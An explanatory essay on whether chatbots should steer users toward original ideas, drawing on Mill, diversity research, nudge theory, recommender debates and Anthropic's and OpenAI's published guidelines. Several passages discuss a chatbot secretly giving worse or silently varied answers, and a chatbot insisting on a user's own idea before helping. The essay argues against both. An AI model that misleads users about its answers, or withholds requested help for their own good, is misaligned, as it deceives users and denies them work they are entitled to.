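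### Mill on individuality

The classic defense of originality is the third chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought that people's powers of judgment, like their muscles, improve only with use. He wrote that someone who lets the world choose her plan of life needs no ability except "the ape-like one of imitation". Mill also thought that unconventional people benefit everyone else, because nobody can know which ways of living are good until somebody tries them, and others can then copy the "experiments of living" that succeed.

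Both points apply to chatbots. A student who accepts a suggested essay topic misses some practice in choosing one, and if thousands of students accept the same topic, they try out fewer ideas as a group.

But Mill's arguments don't support imposing originality on people. In the same book, he argued that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel her, and that even a genius can claim only "freedom to point out the way". By that standard, a chatbot may offer Ana an unusual idea and explain its advantages, but it shouldn't withhold the ordinary one. Mill also wanted people's choices to express their own character, so Ana would still be imitating if she took up an odd idea only because the chatbot favored odd ideas.

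### Do varied groups solve problems better?

Supporters of diversity often add that varied groups are better at solving problems. They usually cite a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani also rely on. In Hong and Page's simulation, problem solvers look for a high value on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver has an ordered set of three different step sizes from 1 to 12, such as 3, 7 and 12, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers. A solver checks the point ahead at each of these distances, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps helps.

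Hong and Page compared the ten solvers that did best alone with ten chosen at random. Group members took turns, each starting where the last one had stopped. The random group finished about two points higher, because the best ten had similar step sizes and tended to get stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a random group will almost surely beat a group of the best individuals if both the groups and the pool they come from are large enough.

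In 2014, the mathematician Abigail Thompson found a mistake in the theorem and argued that the corrected version is trivial. The theorem assumes that whenever the search gets stuck short of the best answer, someone in the pool can improve on it. A large enough random group will include that person, so it succeeds by assumption. The pool is also large enough to contain many copies of the single best solver, and the "best" group consists entirely of these copies. The theorem therefore compares one solver with a group that has every skill the problem requires.

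The simulation avoids this objection because its ten best solvers are all different. But Patrick Grim and colleagues found in 2019 that the simulation's result depends on the values being random. When neighboring points have similar values, so that what works at one point tends to work nearby, the best solvers often win.

Even if the result held generally, it would apply to people who use different methods and build on each other's partial solutions. That is a reason to want varied methods in a research team, but it gives a company almost no reason to push someone writing alone toward a more unusual metaphor.

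### A cost that users impose on each other

A better argument for steering appeals to its effect on other people. When Ana submits a planter, Ben's planter becomes less distinctive, but she has no reason to take his loss into account. Economists call this an externality, a harm that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. A ban on dumping factory waste in a river is not paternalistic, because it protects people downstream. Steering Ana to protect Ben is not paternalistic toward her for the same reason.

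Suppose that 100 people write slogans for a living. An AI idea is worth 6 points more than the writer's own idea, but it loses 0.1 points for every other writer who uses the AI. If $k$ writers use it, their total gain is

$$k\,\big(6 - 0.1(k-1)\big)$$

With these invented figures, the results are as follows.

| Writers using AI | Gain per user | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.1 | 93 |
| 60 | 0.1 | 6 |
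| 100 | −3.9 | −390 |

The total is highest with about 30 users, so stopping everyone from using the AI would be a mistake. If writers could see how many others were using it, they would keep joining until there were about 60, when almost all the benefit would be gone. If they couldn't see the number, all 100 might join and end up worse off than without the AI.

Steering the writers is only one remedy. Telling them how many others use the AI would prevent the worst outcome. If the developer also made the suggestions more varied, so that each extra user took 0.02 points from each of the others instead of 0.1, all 100 writers could use the AI and gain about 4 points each without trying harder to be original.

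The argument is weaker than the comparison with pollution suggests, because not every loss counts as a harm. Mill pointed out that people who succeed in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination benefit from other people's loss, but the losers have no right to be protected from it. Ben has no more right to be the only person with a planter than a baker has to be the only baker on the street. The argument is more convincing when the public loses something, such as when scientists test fewer hypotheses.

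It also doesn't apply when overlap is harmless, as with a plan for tonight's dinner. When overlap matters, one user adds very little to it, while the developer supplies similar ideas to everyone. It seems fairer to ask the developer to vary the suggestions than to ask Ana to do more work.

Steering can also be wrong without being paternalistic. If a company secretly gave Ana a worse idea to make the overall pool of ideas more varied, it would be sacrificing her interests to other people's.

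### What users want instead

Many requests have nothing to do with originality. Someone who asks how much of a medicine to take wants the correct answer, someone writing to a bereaved colleague probably wants conventional wording, and someone whose report is due in an hour wants a quick answer. Even a novelist with an unusual plot may want an ordinary name for the lawyer in chapter three.

Originality also competes with other values, such as loyalty to a tradition, and cultures weigh it differently. In a 1999 study, Heejung Kim and Hazel Markus let people choose from a few pens in two colors. European Americans picked the less common color more often than East Asians did. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues later compared Americans with Japanese people and found that the difference largely disappeared when they specified the situation, for instance by saying that the person would choose last.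 So people who take the common pen may be trying to be considerate or to avoid making a bad impression.

A chatbot that treated every common choice as a lack of imagination would misread such people. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI suggestions made Indians' writing more like Americans'. A system that pushed everyone to stand out could make texts less similar while spreading another preference that is stronger in some cultures than in others.

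Steering also gives companies influence over how people think. If one developer decides what counts as an original idea, its users may all move in the same direction, much as GPT-5.4 put "quasar" in nearly every list of supposedly unrelated words. Letting outside experts decide, as with ImpactBench's standards for good behavior, makes the decision less commercial, but users still don't make it themselves.

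### Is leaving a model alone neutral?

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and whatever goes there will sell better. A chatbot likewise has to suggest some idea first. Its usual suggestions are repetitive partly because of the examples and rewards developers chose in training, so a company that leaves its model alone is keeping the results of its earlier decisions.

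Critics reply that unavoidable influence doesn't excuse deliberate steering. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accept that something always shapes people's choices, but argue that steering people by using flaws in their decision-making still threatens their control over those choices. Critics could add that the current default may partly reflect what people want, because companies train chatbots on people's preferences between answers.

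The first reply is persuasive, especially against hidden steering. The second is weaker because raters usually compare two answers to one request. They don't judge what happens when thousands of people receive the same answer, so their ratings don't show that they would accept that outcome.

Thaler and Sunstein's argument shows that a developer needs a reason for whatever default it chooses, but not that the default should favor originality. A reasonable test is what most users would choose if they understood how the system worked and the drawbacks of the alternatives.

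### Playing safe within a person's tastes

Sandra Matz of Columbia Business School says AI tends to "play it safe within a user's preferences", CBS News reports in *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*. Giving each person more of what they already like may therefore not be as neutral a policy as it seems.

*The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents that make choices on a person's behalf. The first study used data on 1,000 American Facebook users. GPT-4o was given pairs of pages that a user followed, such as those of two musicians, and picked one from each pair. A generic agent had no information about the user, while a personalized agent received the user's age and gender, ten other pages the user followed, and a summary of the user's posts. The researchers compared both agents' picks with random picks from the same pairs.

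In the second study, 348 people chose films, books and podcasts from catalogs of 150. Agents running on GPT-5-mini then chose the same number of items for them. This time the personalized agent worked from a summary of the person's ChatGPT history, and the study compared the agents' choices with people's own.

The table gives effect sizes relative to each study's comparison. "Distinctiveness" means choosing less popular items. The other two rows for each study measure how varied one person's choices are. The upper row measures variety across categories such as sports or drama. The lower row measures it by the personalities of a page's followers in the first study, and by the distance between items' embeddings in the second.

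| Measure | Generic agent | Personalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Study 1: range of categories | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Study 1: second measure of range | +0.12 | −0.09 |
| Study 2: distinctiveness | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Study 2: range of categories | +0.29 | −0.02 |
| Study 2: second measure of range | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The generic agent clearly favored popular items. The personalized agent is the one that should choose safe options within a user's preferences, but the evidence that it does is mixed. The personalized agent narrowed people's range on both measures in the first study but on only one in the second, where its choices were also less popular than people's own.

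The second study is more informative because it includes people's actual choices. The first used random choices as its comparison, which could make any consistent taste, even the user's own, look narrow.

The result still matters for the debate about paternalism, because variety can be part of what a person wants. Suppose someone chooses a comedy 70% of the time and a documentary 30% of the time. An agent that always picks the most likely choice will give her only comedies, so adding documentaries would match her preferences better. Matz and colleagues found that the losses grew when agents chose items one at a time, as one would expect if each choice ignores the ones before it.

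They also found that gentle steering, which changed only the order of a catalog, hardly affected how distinctive or varied people's choices were. People saw all 150 items in a random order, an order chosen by a generic AI, or one chosen by a personalized AI. An AI that makes the choice has far more influence than one that rearranges the options. Matz and colleagues suggest giving users a dial for how much to explore, which would leave that decision to them.

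### The precedent of news recommendation

News organizations have debated a similar question about the software that picks articles for each reader. If a reader clicks only on football, should the software also show her articles about politics? The legal scholar Natali Helberger and her colleagues argue that the answer depends on what one thinks the media should do for democracy. In 2021, Sanne Vrijenhoek, Helberger and others set out four possibilities, which can be simplified as follows.

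| View of democracy | What the football fan should see |
|---|---|
| Liberal | Mostly football, if that is what she wants |
| Participatory | The news that citizens need, presented in a way that suits her |
| Deliberative | The issues other readers also see, with opposing views on equal terms |
| Critical | Voices that mainstream coverage leaves out |

Each view implies a different measure of success. A page full of football would pass under the liberal view and fail under the other three. Similarly, a developer who wants a chatbot to promote "diversity" has to say what the diversity is for before anyone can measure it.

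More difference between people isn't always better, either. On the participatory and deliberative views, readers should see many of the same stories, because people can't debate an issue that only some of them have heard of. Students have to read the same novel to discuss it in class, even if the teacher hopes for 30 different interpretations. A score that rewarded every difference between users would be lower when they read the same things.

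In a 2015 article, Helberger considered whether public broadcasters should only make varied choices easy or also encourage them. Public broadcasters have a stronger justification for encouraging variety than most chatbot companies, because they have a public mission and people know that editors select the content. Companies usually present general-purpose chatbots as tools for the user's own goals.

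The European Union's Digital Services Act takes a more modest approach. It requires online platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, and the largest platforms must offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling the user. These rules inform readers and give them a choice without prescribing how varied their reading should be. Similar rules would suit chatbots, although it is harder to explain why a language model suggested a planter than why a website ranked one article above another.

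### Making people think first

Designers can also steer people by making them think before they accept an AI's answer. Researchers call these techniques cognitive forcing functions and have mostly tested whether they reduce overreliance, where people accept AI output they should have questioned.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks with an AI system that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, a second answered what-if questions about changing a key step, and a third did both. A fourth group went straight to the draft. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. But participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so their opinions were a poor guide to which questions reduced overreliance. Ghosh and colleagues also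 conclude that combining prompts may be ineffective or even harmful.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues found a sharper conflict in a 2021 experiment with 199 people, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance on the AI, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it the most. The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't, so the people who rely most on AI may benefit least from them.

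People don't always dislike having to think for themselves first. Participants in Qin and colleagues' study felt more ownership of their ideas when they had to come up with some before using GPT-4. Perhaps people mind a delay less when it lets them contribute their own ideas.

Reducing overreliance on AI also doesn't necessarily make people's answers more varied. If everyone became better at spotting an AI's mistakes, they might all arrive at the same correct answer.

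Someone may dislike a prompt and still be willing to accept it, just as people complain about exercise classes they chose and paid to attend. But when someone hasn't agreed to the extra work, her annoyance is a good reason to let her skip it. If she can't, she may switch to another chatbot.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to

The two companies' published guidelines for their models support independent thinking but also limit how much the models steer people. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) lists "fostering independent thinking over reliance on Claude" among its aims. Anthropic's reasoning resembles the argument from externalities. Claude talks to so many people at once that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic therefore wants to avoid "excessive dependence on AI or a homogenization of views".

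This reasoning also applies to steering people toward originality, since that too would nudge many people at once. The passage is about opinions and how people reason about evidence, so it doesn't settle whether Claude should give different essay topics to different students.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) favors making as many instructions as possible easy to override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". OpenAI rewrote the document in October 2026 around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

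*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new spec's warning that a model undermines human agency, "risking paternalism or worse", when it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out something the user has overlooked, for example that she might regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

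Under this rule, a chatbot could tell Ana that many people suggest planters, but it could not leave the planter out on the assumption that she would really prefer to be original. That limit seems right, because what Ana lacks is information about other people's ideas.

These documents describe what the companies want, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave this way.

### A student asks for essay ideas

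Suppose 30 students have to write about how technology has changed their town, and each asks the same chatbot for ideas. The chatbot could answer directly, give each student different ideas without telling them, offer a choice of modes, or ask for the student's own idea first.

| Policy | Did she consent? | Can she see what is happening? | Can she easily refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | Yes, she asked for ideas | Partly, since she can't see her classmates' lists | Yes |
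| Vary answers silently | To the ideas, but not to the method | No | No, because she doesn't know about it |
| Offer modes | Yes | Yes, if the labels are accurate | Yes, at the cost of an extra step |
| Ask for her idea first | Not unless she or her school chose this | Yes | Only if she can skip the question |

Answering directly respects the request, but the students may not get what they expect. If all 30 students receive the same five topics and each picks one at random, a student has a 99.8% chance of sharing her topic with at least one classmate. Some students wouldn't mind, but others would have asked for something else if they had known.

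If the chatbot instead gave each student one topic at random from 300, the chance would fall to about 9%. If all the topics are equally good, a student loses nothing and nothing she wanted is overridden, so this is hard to call paternalistic. The problem is doing it secretly, which becomes serious if some topics are worse. Anthropic's constitution rules out intentionally giving a lower-quality answer while implying that it is the model's best, and a student given a poor topic for the sake of variety could fairly complain that the chatbot had done this. She would also be at a disadvantage if the teacher graded students against each other. A visible note that suggestions differ between users, with a way to see the most common ones, would solve most of the problem.

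Letting people choose a mode, such as "common topics", "unusual topics" or "help me develop my own", is the best way to get their consent. But a menu before every answer would be tiresome, and many people would keep whichever mode came first, so the developer would still make much of the decision. The modes also have to work as labeled. If every student who chose "unusual topics" got the same topic, the label would be misleading.

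Asking for the student's idea first is fully visible to her and probably helps her own thinking the most. It is also the most intrusive policy, particularly if she asked because she had no ideas. Insisting on an answer because the effort is good for her is plainly paternalistic, but letting her skip the question interferes only slightly. The question could be what the Model Spec calls a guideline, which context can override, so if she mentions that the essay is due in an hour, the assistant should give her the list.

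A school can reasonably go further with its own tutoring software. If the purpose of an assignment is to learn how to find a topic, a chatbot that supplies one defeats that purpose. Teachers can explain the rule in advance, and they have the authority to require work that students would rather avoid, whereas an adult using a general-purpose chatbot hasn't given anyone that authority.

The best policy for a general-purpose chatbot is probably to give varied topics of similar quality straight away, disclose that other users see different ones, and offer in one sentence to start from the student's own idea instead. A student who still wants the most common topic should get it, along with good help in writing about it.
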